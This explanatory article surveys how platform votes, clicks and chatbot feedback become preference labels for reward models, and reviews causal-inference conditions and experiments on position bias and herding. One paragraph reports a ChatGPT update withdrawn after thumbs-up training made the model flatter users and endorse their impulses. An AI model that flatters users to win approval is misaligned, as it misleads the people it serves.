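# Inferring human preferences from platform votes and clicks: causal designs and how well they work

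## How platform votes become training labels for AI

AI developers get training data by inferring from feedback on websites and apps (votes, likes, clicks, copied passages) which of two texts people like better. A preference label records that people prefer one text to another for the same prompt, and developers use millions of these labels to shape how language models write. The votes a text receives depend on more than its merit, because people have to see it before they can vote and the votes already showing may sway them. Separating these influences is a problem of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would have happened under other circumstances, such as if the same answer had appeared two places higher on the page or an hour earlier.

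### What a reward model does with a label

A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but doesn't determine which of many fluent replies it should give. Nobody can write a formula for a good reply, but people can compare two replies and pick one, so developers collect these choices and train a second model, called the reward model, to reproduce them. The reward model takes a prompt and a reply and outputs one number, which is higher for replies that people would probably prefer. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction to it.

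The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives reply A the score r_A and reply B the score r_B, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A score of 2 for A and 1 for B gives a probability of about 73% that a person picks A. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. During training, when a label marks A as the preferred reply, the software penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to A, which here is 0.31. If the label had marked B instead, the penalty would have been 1.31. Over many pairs, training adjusts the model so that its scores fit the labels.

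That arithmetic includes no check on whether a label is right. Random mistakes shrink the gaps between scores, but with enough pairs the order stays the same. Mistakes that all go in the same direction are worse. If early answers win most of their pairs because they were posted early, the reward model will learn to favour whatever those answers have in common, such as brevity or a joke in the first line, and the language model will learn to produce it.

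### Why developers turn to platforms

Paid annotators are the standard source of labels. Lambert's *Preference Data* puts the cost of collecting them well in the hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and describes a contract of about $500,000, with six weeks of deliveries, as a smaller one. Buyers often discard part of the early batches.

Forums hold far more comparisons, which people have already made for free. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen group trained reward models on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose largest member is the programming site Stack Overflow. They paired answers to the same question that had different vote totals and labelled the one with the higher total as preferred. If the person who asked the question had accepted an answer, that counted as one more upvote. They did not adjust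 the labels for when each answer appeared or how many people saw it. The team put the resulting model through a further round of preference training and then used it in its own RLHF pipeline, where it brought gains of 4% to 8% on in-house evaluations. Crude vote labels therefore carry some useful signal, though it is harder to say how much of that signal reflects preference.

Another objection to using annotators, besides cost, is that they follow guidelines written by researchers, and their judgements may not match what ordinary users want. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), working at Meta, make this argument in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. It seems right, but forum voters are also an unrepresentative sample. According to the documentation of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, Reddit's users are disproportionately male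 and from Western, English-speaking countries.

### The raw material

Reddit and Stack Exchange both let users vote an item up or down, and both show a score. On Stack Exchange the score is upvotes minus downvotes, and Reddit adds one. Scores are often small. In Wang and colleagues' Stack Exchange data, most questions had only one answer and so yielded no pair, most answers had fewer than ten upvotes, and many had none. A typical label therefore depends on only a few people's votes.

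Platforms also differ in how freely users can vote. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) explained that the site limited each user to 30 votes a day and deducted reputation points from users who downvoted, while Reddit users could downvote without penalty. A lack of downvotes is therefore a better sign for a Reddit comment than for a Stack Overflow answer.

Search engines record clicks rather than votes. People don't click on a result to rate it, and they click partly by habit. Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, cite a finding by Joachims and colleagues that participants trusted Google's ranking enough to click on highly placed links regardless of their quality or relevance.

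Chatbots produce a third kind of trace. Many have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some occasionally show two replies side by side and ask which is better. With others, developers infer approval from behaviour, such as whether a user copies a reply or skips past it. Exposure matters little here, because usually only the person who asked for the reply sees it. Developers instead have to deal with missing feedback. Only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot get the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that Han and colleagues used, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that a satisfied reader may well copy nothing.

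User approval can be a poor guide even when it is measured perfectly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names the thumbs data as a likely contributor, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Correcting for visibility would not have helped, because the users had seen the replies and liked them.

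### How platforms order what they show

A popular thread holds more answers than most people will read, so the order matters. Stack Exchange sorts answers by score by default, and almost everyone sees that ranking. Its staff reported in 2022 that about 0.25% of visitors clicked the sort buttons.

Sorting by score favours whoever came first. Early comments are the ones people see first, and they have had longer to gather votes, so a good late comment can sit near the bottom where few readers scroll. *New best comment sorting system*, a text on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives this as the reason for an alternative order called "best", which Reddit adopted in 2009. "Best" treats the votes so far as an opinion poll. It imagines that everybody saw the comment and voted, and asks what share of upvotes the comment would get at the least, with 95% confidence. If a comment has n votes and a share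 p of them are upvotes, the answer is a formula that Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927:

$$\text{lower bound} = \frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z \approx 1.645$$

Reddit's "best" sort ranks comments by the lower bound on their share of upvotes. A comment with a single upvote has a lower bound of 0.27, even though all its votes are positive. Ten upvotes and one downvote give 0.68, and forty upvotes and twenty downvotes give 0.56. The third comment would rank first by score, with 20 points against 9 for the second, but "best" puts the second on top. Randall Munroe, who explained the system for Reddit in a passage that Stack Overflow quotes, saw another advantage in it. If the formula ranks a comment too high based on few votes, the high position will soon bring in more votes, and the formula will correct the ranking.

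Sorting by "Best" reduces the head start but doesn't account for how many people read each comment. A comment with ten upvotes and one downvote ranks the same whether twenty people read it or two thousand, because readers who don't vote aren't counted. An opinion poll also needs a fair sample, and the people who reach the bottom of a long thread are unlikely to be one.

Feeds of new material also weigh recency. According to mitodl's *Sorting*, a set of developers' notes, the "hot" ranking in the older, public version of Reddit's code uses a logarithmic scale on which a post needs ten times as many net votes to rank level with one 12.5 hours newer, such as 100 votes against 10. The current formula for r/popular, Reddit's site-wide feed of trending posts, is proprietary.

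### The loop, and what it does to a label

Votes raise an item's rank in these orderings. When readers start at the top, a higher rank means more people see the item, and some of them vote on it too.

Chan and colleagues measured part of this loop from outside the platform. They recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular every two minutes for eleven months in 2022 and 2023, and analysed 10,000 of the posts. To better isolate cause and effect, they compared moments at which posts were alike in age, rank, title wording and number of comments. A post with more than 11 comments in the previous ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of climbing by the next snapshot. Climbing at least one place in turn raised the rate of new comments by about 8%, and climbing at least five places raised it by about 10%. The small difference between those two figures is a little odd if visibility explains the whole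 effect, although the two groups overlap. Some of the effect may come from posts that were catching on anyway. This part of the study also measured comments rather than votes. For votes, the study found only an association (a doubling of recent votes went with about 15% higher odds of moving up), so it does not establish whether a higher rank leads to more votes.

In an invented example, 5% of people who read answer A would upvote it, compared with 10% for answer B. A went up within minutes of the question, and 1,000 people have seen it. B came the next day and sits further down the page, so only 200 people have seen it. A now has 50 upvotes and B has 20. Labeling the answer with more upvotes as preferred would select A, and the reward model would train on the reverse of what readers prefer.

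An item's exposure is the number of people who saw it, 1,000 for A and 200 for B. Its approval rate is the share of people who would vote for it if they saw it under standard conditions, 5% for A and 10% for B. Researchers in this field usually mean the approval rate when they write about an item's "quality". That is narrower than the everyday meaning, because an answer can be wrong and still be widely liked.

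Position bias is the effect of an item's place in a list on the votes or clicks it gets, with its content held fixed. It works partly through exposure, since fewer people reach the bottom, and partly through trust in the ranking, as with the Google users. Herding is the effect of visible votes on later votes, with content and position held fixed. The Stanford documentation notes that its labels may differ from what readers would choose if each voted without seeing the score. Position bias and herding are hard to tell apart on a page sorted by score, because the answer with the highest score is also at the top.

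Another problem is confounders, which affect both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, a researcher might compare votes on long and short answers to learn whether readers like length. But well-known authors may write longer answers, and they also have followers who vote for whatever they write. The researcher would then attribute votes to length that were due to the author's fame. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a similar problem with chatbots. Medical experts ask niche questions, get replies full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices without information about who made them may predict that everyone likes jargon.

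All of this arises because forum scores and chat logs are observational data, meaning that nobody controlled who saw what, whereas in randomised data this is decided by chance. Han and colleagues used both kinds of data to study Meta's chatbot. In the logs, they found that new users whose share of Love reactions was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. Good replies may have kept them, or cheerful people may be more likely both to give Love reactions and to come back. The team adjusted for a few differences, such as how many prompts each person wrote, but it had no measure of cheerfulness. Later it assigned users at random to one of three versions of the model, and the version trained most heavily towards Love reactions drew 28% more of them. Random assignment had spread cheerful people roughly evenly across the three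 groups, so the difference came from the replies.

An outsider with a copy of Stack Exchange's data cannot randomize the order in which past readers saw the answers. They can instead look for experiments that someone else ran, find cases where exposure happened to vary regardless of content, or compare items so similar that differences in visibility cancel out. Whether each approach can separate what readers like from what they happened to see depends on its own assumptions, some of which are hard to believe.

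## What has to be assumed before a vote total can reveal a preference

On average, a text's score follows from its exposure and its readers' votes:

$$\text{score} = \text{exposure} \times (\text{upvote rate} - \text{downvote rate})$$

where the upvote rate is the share of viewers who upvote the text and the downvote rate is the share who downvote it. The score is public, but the exposure usually isn't, and one number cannot reveal both of the factors behind it. The table gives two invented accounts of how answer A reached 40 points and answer B reached 20.

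| Account | Answer | Exposure | Upvote rate | Downvote rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | A | 400 | 12% | 2% | 40 |
| | B | 400 | 6% | 1% | 20 |
| Unequal exposure | A | 2,000 | 3% | 1% | 40 |
| | B | 250 | 10% | 2% | 20 |

If answers A and B had equal exposure, A's net rate (upvotes minus downvotes, per viewer) is twice B's. If A had eight times as many viewers, B's net rate is four times A's. Both cases produce the same scores, so a researcher can't infer from the scores which answer readers like better. Separate counts of upvotes and downvotes help only a little. An answer with 48 upvotes and 8 downvotes has an upvote rate six times its downvote rate regardless of exposure, but those counts could come from 400 viewers of whom 14% voted or 4,000 of whom 1.4% did.

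Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, used a model of this form to study Reddit and Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers. The model builds on the examination hypothesis from research on search advertising, in which a user looks at position j with probability p_j and, if they look, clicks on item i with probability q_i. If an item only ever appears in one position, doubling p_j and halving q_i leaves the expected clicks unchanged. Observing the item in several positions makes it possible to separate the effect of position from the item's appeal, provided that its appeal stays constant and that each position has similar readers. Either assumption can fail. Stoddard left out discussion threads such as those on r/AskReddit because comments change the thread's own appeal. An article at position 50 on r/news probably reaches only visitors to r/news,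 whereas at position 1 it may also appear on Reddit's front page, where different readers vote on it.

### The choice that a label stands for

A preference label describes a choice between two texts, so the target is the probability that a reader drawn at random from a stated population would pick text A over text B when asked which is better. The reader sees both texts for the same prompt, side by side in random order, with no scores displayed.

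Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write the reader's answer as L(x; y, y′), which is 1 if the reader would pick text y over text y′ for prompt x, and 0 otherwise. In causal inference this is a potential outcome, and every reader has one for every pair of texts, including pairs they never see. An annotator who compares two replies reveals one of these outcomes, but forum voters don't directly reveal any, because someone who upvotes A may never have scrolled down to B, and someone who read both can upvote both.

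The share of people who approve of a text is different from the share who prefer it to another text, and the two measures can rank a pair of texts in opposite orders even when everybody has seen both. Suppose 100 people read A and B, and 55 like both but prefer B, while the other 45 like only A. If people upvote whatever they like, A gets 100 upvotes and B gets 55. If they have to choose, B wins 55 to 45. Hiding the scores and shuffling the order would not change this. A reward model trained on the choices would put B ahead by ln(55/45), or about 0.2, while a label based on the vote totals would favour A.

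Readers' choices are not obviously a better guide than their approval, since showing everyone A would please all 100 readers, while showing everyone B would give 45 of them something they don't like. But the Bradley-Terry formula treats labels as choices, so a developer who uses approval instead is training on a different quantity.

Approval and choice agree if both depend on a single value for each text, as in the model that *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) uses to combine thumbs-up ratings with pairwise comparisons. Even then, upvotes do little to distinguish two answers that nearly everyone likes. Ratings can be cheaper to collect, but comparisons can be far more effective at ordering the top candidates. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) likewise finds that coarse ratings need more data than comparisons to produce a fine-grained ranking, even when the ratings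 are noiseless.

It is harder to say how often approval and choice diverge among real readers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate chatbot replies individually from 1 to 7, and separately had people choose between the same replies in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The ratings and choices agreed in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons. In most of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners in only 14% of comparisons.

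Annotators also disagree with each other when they use the same method. On the choosing task, one annotator's verdicts matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side answered "equal". Under the same scoring, agreement between ratings and choices rises to about 63%. Disagreement between annotators could therefore explain most of the mismatch between ratings and choices.

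Bansal and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence of a systematic difference. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both collected from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people judged the picks by choosing, the model trained on choices raised the win rate against a reference system by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were about 4 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on ratings, a difference too small to show which did better with 553 test prompts.

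### When observed labels reveal the choice

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions that together make it possible to recover the target from observed labels. They considered people who see two replies and pick one, so votes have to meet these conditions and others.

Consistency requires the recorded label to match the choice the person would make on seeing that pair. Herding violates this because a reader may react differently to the same answer when it shows 3 points than when it shows 300, so the reader has no single response to the text. A more basic problem with labels from vote totals is that "A beats B" compares totals that different people produced, and it may not match the choice any of them would make.

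Unconfoundedness requires that which pair a reader sees is unrelated to which text they would choose. On forums it fails because readers select their own threads. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who like jargon. Similarly, a thread on compiler internals attracts people who enjoy dense answers, while a beginners' thread attracts people who don't. A researcher who compares votes across the two threads will mistake a difference between readers for a difference between texts. Comparing votes within each group of readers would solve this, but the public data from Reddit and Stack Exchange don't include who cast each vote.

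Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran a simulation in which they varied how closely a labeller's objective matched the type of prompt the labeller saw. They used chatbot conversations in which each pair of replies had one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, some of them synthetic. When the match was perfect, labellers who cared about helpfulness saw only ordinary requests. All three reward models then got just under 55% of cases right when labellers were paired with the other type of prompt, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved as the match loosened, and improved further when the model was trained to ignore clues about the type of prompt. But every model received the labeller's objective as an input, which vote data don't include.

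Positivity requires every combination of prompt and texts to have some chance of appearing. If all three conditions hold, then

$$E[L(x; y, y')] = E[L \mid X = x, Y = y, Y' = y']$$

The left side is the target, and the right side is the share of people who picked y among those who saw that pair. If that share is P, inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward difference of ln(P/(1−P)).

No collection of texts satisfies positivity literally, since people have written only a tiny fraction of what they could write. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar offer a version based on features of the texts, such as topic, length and accuracy. Latent sufficiency means that the features capture everything about a text that affects its reward. Latent positivity means that every combination of features has some chance of appearing. If both hold, choices between existing texts predict choices between new ones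 with the same features. Latent positivity fails on a platform where some features never occur together. For example, if moderators delete every joke from a science forum, researchers can't tell from the votes whether readers would have enjoyed the jokes.

Features that only tend to occur together also cause problems. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated labels from a known formula that weighted a reply's truthfulness at one quarter and its instruction-following at three quarters. They trained reward models on data with different degrees of correlation between the two qualities, then tested them on replies where the correlation was negative. Accuracy fell from 64.5% after training on uncorrelated qualities to 57.8% after training at a correlation of 0.9. On replies that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. A developer who tests a reward model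 only on held-out votes from the same forum could therefore miss most of the loss in accuracy.

This framework assumes that each labeller saw both texts. To apply it to votes, a researcher must also assume either that the two texts had equal exposure or that the difference can be corrected for. A missing vote is ambiguous too, because a user may like a text but not be inclined to vote. For chatbot logs, Wang and colleagues model a copied reply as the product of liking it and being inclined to act.

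Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Weaker conditions may be enough when the data come from several different environments, which is encouraging for anyone working with platforms.

### Why more votes don't remove a bias

A quantity is identified if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of the kind available would reveal it. Estimation concerns how close a finite sample can get to that quantity. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an automated judge that favours long replies. Without unbiased human judgements to compare it with, collecting more of the judge's scores gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

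Suppose readers would choose the earlier of two answers 40% of the time, but the earlier answer has the higher score in 60% of pairs because more people saw it. A researcher who inferred preference from scores in 100 pairs would estimate 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With a million pairs, the margin would shrink to 0.1 points, but the estimate would still be 60% instead of 40%. Large datasets such as WorldPM's 15 million Stack Exchange pairs reduce random error, but their size doesn't correct the bias from unequal exposure.

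Data that can't settle a question may still narrow the possible answers. Frauen and colleagues suggest partial identification, which works out the range of answers that fit the data, and sensitivity analysis, which tests how far the conclusion depends on an assumption. In the example where answer A has 40 points and B has 20, A has the higher net rate as long as fewer than twice as many people saw A as saw B. A researcher who can argue that A had at most 1.5 times B's exposure doesn't need the exact figure. If A might have had three times B's exposure, the order remains uncertain. The Stanford dataset keeps only pairs in which the later comment has the higher score, which relies on a rough version of this argument.

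Identification doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Correcting for exposure usually means modelling who saw what, and mistakes in that model carry over into the estimated preferences. Frauen and colleagues recommend double machine learning, which predicts votes (the outcome) and exposure (the treatment) from the other available information, then estimates the effect from the part of each that the predictions leave unexplained. This makes the result less sensitive to errors in the models.

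### Whose preference the reward model learns

Voters disagree with one another, but a standard reward model has to give each text a single number. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the voter is. They prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks texts by Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. If A is the set of texts, the Borda count of a text a is

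$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

which is the average probability that a voter prefers it to the alternatives.

The Borda winner, the candidate with the most votes summed over all head-to-head contests, can lose a direct vote to another candidate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 21 voters rank four candidates. Candidate C beats each of the others head to head, including B by 11 to 10. But B beats D by 21 to 0, while C beats D by only 14 to 7. Across all the contests, B gets 44 votes and C gets 38. A reward model trained on these choices would therefore score B above C, so even perfect labels for every pair don't guarantee that a reward model will agree with the majority on each one.

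Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the data, and on a forum those are whatever people happened to post. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) construct a case with two equally common types of user and three replies. Raising the third reply's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, and collecting more labels doesn't help. Those two replies are almost level, so the example shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common. The team also found that a moderate change in the mix of alternatives changed the top-ranked answer in a model fitted to a Pew survey of 5,101 people about electric cars.

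Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that asks students whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. To use invented numbers, suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of satisfaction from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Showing it raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points, but 80% of the labels count against it. The team proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Bradley-Terry training does recover this ranking under certain conditions, notably when individual differences act like the same random noise on every text.

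The same team tested the effect of mixed standards on real labels, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies. A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of cases, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on an unmarked mix of harmlessness and helpfulness labels. Pooling votes from communities with different standards creates the same kind of hidden context.

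Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be when each user supplies one comparison and chooses the better reply about 99% of the time if the two replies differ as much as possible. In the worst case, the best available option gives 2.5 times the average satisfaction that any training method can guarantee. For RLHF, this ratio may have no upper limit if the two texts in a pair are not drawn independently, which is likely when a developer selects pairs by posting time or difference in score. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases.

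Upvotes may reflect strength of feeling better than choices do. Gölz and colleagues cite a result by Caragiannis and Procaccia that if each person votes for an option with a probability equal to the value they place on it, the vote total is an unbiased estimate of the option's total value. This suggests that forum upvotes could track total value if readers who like a text twice as much are twice as likely to upvote it, and if exposure is equal. In the Pell Grant example, the students who need the information might upvote it while most of the others don't vote. The same property would let a small group of devoted fans outweigh a larger group of mildly interested readers.

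## Experiments that measured how far visibility and earlier votes move scores

On a page sorted by score, position bias and herding occur together. To add herding to the examination hypothesis, let v be the probability that a visitor looks at a given position, r the share of viewers who would vote for the answer if they saw no score, and h the factor by which the visible score raises or lowers that share. Then

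$$P(\text{vote}) = v \times r \times h$$

On a page sorted by score, the top item always has the highest score, so experimenters can't use votes from that page to separate the effect of visibility (v) from the effect of earlier votes (h). They can separate the two by hiding the scores and varying the order, by showing the scores and shuffling the order, or by adding votes at random on a site where votes don't affect the order.

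### Download counts in parallel worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) described a website, later known as MusicLab, where 14,341 people could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Most participants were teenagers and young adults from the United States. The site randomly assigned a fifth of them to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else went into one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each and also saw how many earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. The download counts started at zero in every world, so each song built up eight separate counts.

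A song's share of downloads in the independent group served as the measure of its quality. To measure how much luck affected success, the team compared each song's share across worlds:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{28} \sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|$$

Here m_{i,j} is song i's share of all downloads in world j, and 28 is the number of pairs of the eight worlds. If a song has 2% of downloads in one world and 5% in another, that pair adds three percentage points to the sum.

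In the first of two experiments, the site showed the songs in a grid, in a new random order for each person. A song's position therefore did not depend on its download count, and any difference from the independent group came from seeing the counts. In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the independent group. Songs' shares of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group.

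The second experiment put the songs in a single column, sorted by downloads in the eight worlds and shuffled in the independent group. The songs' success became even more unequal and unpredictable. Quality still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

Salganik and colleagues attributed the increase to stronger social influence, but sorting also gave popular songs better positions. The share of female participants also rose from 36% in the first experiment to 74% in the second, probably because the team recruited from different parts of the same youth website. The first experiment is clean evidence that visible counts affect choices. The increase between the two experiments combines the effects of herding and position bias, and perhaps of differences in layout and audience.

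### List order with the votes hidden

Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, tested how the order of a list alone affects what people recommend. They showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, a list of 100 science stories with no votes displayed and asked which ones they would recommend. They had 1,518 participants after excluding people who recommended more than 20 stories.

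For 199 of these people, the stories appeared in random order. Lerman and Hogg measured a story's appeal as the share of people who voted for it, which is close to what this field calls the approval rate, except that it counts everyone who received the list. For each position, they added up the appeal of the stories shown there and compared the sum with the votes that position received. For example, if the stories shown at the top would be expected to get 20 votes based on their appeal but got 50, the position multiplied votes by 2.5. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower in the list, while appeal varied by a factor of only about four.

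The other participants each saw the stories in one of four other orders. Lerman and Hogg tested two of these orders twice, using separate groups and starting the votes from zero each time.

| Order of stories | Correlation between votes and appeal |
|---|---|
| Same order for everyone | 0.36 |
| The same order reversed | 0.35 |
| Most votes first | 0.53 and 0.56 |
| Most recent vote first | 0.69 and 0.70 |

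Sorting by votes did better than a fixed order, but the list barely changed after about 50 participants because the stories at the top kept collecting votes, so luck in the early votes had lasting effects. Among the most appealing quarter of stories, the correlation between the two runs was only 0.34 when the list was sorted by votes, compared with 0.81 when each new vote moved a story to the top. Sorting by votes thus produced unpredictable winners even though no one saw a score, which suggests that position caused part of what happened in MusicLab's second experiment.

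The 199 people in the random-order group cast about 19 votes per story, so the estimates of appeal are noisy and all the correlations in the table are probably too low. This bias matters less when comparing the orders with one another.

A fivefold difference in attention can reverse many labels. If answer A stayed at the top while people voted and answer B stayed in a position that got a fifth of the attention, A would need more than five times B's score before a researcher could conclude that readers liked it better. The problem is probably smaller in a thread with four answers than in a list of 100 stories, because many more readers will reach the end of the thread.

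### Comparing position with visible votes

In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) repeated the task with the number of earlier votes shown beside each story. They used the random-order group to estimate each position's visibility and each story's appeal, then multiplied the two to predict how many votes each story would get if nobody saw the counts. They compared this prediction with the votes of people who saw the counts.

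Stories with displayed vote counts in the top quarter of the range got about twice as many votes, relative to the prediction, as stories in the bottom quarter. The same ratio was about three for appeal and four for position. Hogg and Lerman concluded that displayed votes mattered about half as much as content or position.

That estimate is rough. Participants saw a story with a vote count about 81,000 times, but the count was in the top quarter only 165 times. The counts were also real votes, which creates a confounder. If the random-order group happened to underrate a story, later participants would have given it more votes than predicted. People after them would have done the same even if they ignored the count, and this would look like herding.

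Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues separated the two effects more directly in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2017). They recruited 1,621 unpaid volunteers through Google advertisements and showed them ten science stories. Each person opened one story, read it, and chose whether to recommend it. The researchers created 16 worlds of about 100 people, four for each condition below. "Recommendation rate" is the share of a story's readers who recommended it, pooled across all the worlds. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in recommendations, from 0 if every story gets the same number to nearly 1 if one story gets them all.

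| Order of stories | Popularity shown? | Gini coefficient | Top story's share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recommendations first | Yes | 0.57 | 50% |
| Highest recommendation rate first | Yes | 0.52 | 35% |
| Highest recommendation rate first | No | 0.45 | 27% |
| Random | No | 0.35 | 19% |

The two middle conditions used the same order at any given moment, so the increase in the top story's share between them, from 27% to 35%, comes from showing popularity. When the stories were also sorted by popularity, the share rose to 50%, and each of the four worlds had a different winner. Abeliuk and colleagues classed two of those winners as low-quality stories. Developers who collected labels from different worlds would have reached different conclusions about which of the ten stories people preferred.

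### Votes added at random on live sites

Paid workers and volunteers may not behave like people on a site they use every day. *Social Influence Bias*, published in *Science* in 2013 by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor, reports an experiment run on a real news-sharing site between December 2010 and May 2011. The researchers kept the site's name secret to protect users' privacy, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. As each of 101,281 comments was posted, they randomly assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no added vote. The site listed comments by time, so the extra vote changed the score that readers saw without moving the comment.

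According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if the researchers had added an upvote. Comments with the added upvote finished with average ratings 25% higher and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. Readers did not offset the added upvote by downvoting more.

Added downvotes, by contrast, led to more downvotes but an even larger increase in upvotes, as if readers were defending comments they thought someone had treated unfairly. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes the net effect as slightly positive and not statistically significant. Duncan Watts, one of MusicLab's creators, wondered in MIT News whether the asymmetry reflected a general habit of positive voting on that site.

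Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Their software picked new posts and comments, randomly gave each one an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and recorded the score four days later. They subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups. Some added votes arrived immediately and others up to an hour later.

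Among 93,019 posts, an added upvote raised the final score by 11% on average, and an added downvote lowered it by 5%. Posts with an added upvote were also about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points. Among comments, the pattern was the reverse of Muchnik's. An added downvote cut the average score by 37%. An added upvote had no significant effect on the average, though tests that compared the whole distribution of scores did detect a difference.

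Reddit's ranking may explain the contrast. An extra vote on Reddit changes both an item's displayed score and its position, so the experiment measured the combined effect of herding and position bias. By default the site displayed only the top 200 comments in a thread, and Glenski and Weninger suggest that one downvote could push a comment in a busy thread out of view, where nobody would upvote it to offset the downvote. They also attribute most of the gain for upvoted posts to visibility. Both explanations are plausible, but Glenski and Weninger did not record the comments' positions in the thread.

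The comment results have a further problem, because the groups differ in size more than chance can plausibly explain. Splitting 96,486 comments at random into three equal groups should put about 32,160 in each, give or take a few hundred, but the upvoted group had 35,704 and the untouched group had 28,952. Something in the assignment or later data collection must have differed between the groups, and the comments in them may not have been comparable to begin with. The three groups of posts were close to equal in size, so the results for posts are more trustworthy.

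### Attention or judgement

A visible score could get more people to read a text, or it could make readers more inclined to approve of it. Dividing votes by the number of readers corrects labels for the first effect but not the second, because a change in readers' judgements also biases the votes per reader.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the MusicLab data with a model that has two steps. A participant first chooses a song to sample, with probability

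$$p_i = \frac{v_i(a_i + d_i)}{\sum_j v_j(a_j + d_j)}$$

where v_i is the visibility of the song's position, a_i is the appeal of its title and band name, and d_i is the number of downloads displayed. The participant then downloads it with probability q_i, which depends only on the song. Suppose two songs both have an appeal of 10, and the first shows 30 downloads while the second shows none. In equally visible positions, people will sample the first song four times as often. If its position is also twice as visible, they will sample it eight times as often. But if 25% of listeners download the first song and 40% download the second, those percentages still show which song listeners like better.

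Krumme and colleagues found that social influence mattered only in the first step, and Abeliuk and colleagues reached the same conclusion about their ten science stories. The share of readers who recommended a story did not differ significantly between the four conditions for any of the ten. Each story had only about 40 readers per condition on average, so a single test could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. Still, if an effect that large had applied to every story, at least a few of the ten tests would probably have come close to significance.

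Hogg and Lerman's evidence suggests the opposite. Participants who clicked through to a full story voted for it 50% of the time when counts were not displayed and 66% of the time when they were. The share was 75% for stories with above-average counts and 65% for those with lower ones. The increase also appeared when Hogg and Lerman compared each story with itself, with and without counts, which is evidence against the explanation that people opened only the more interesting stories when they could see the counts.

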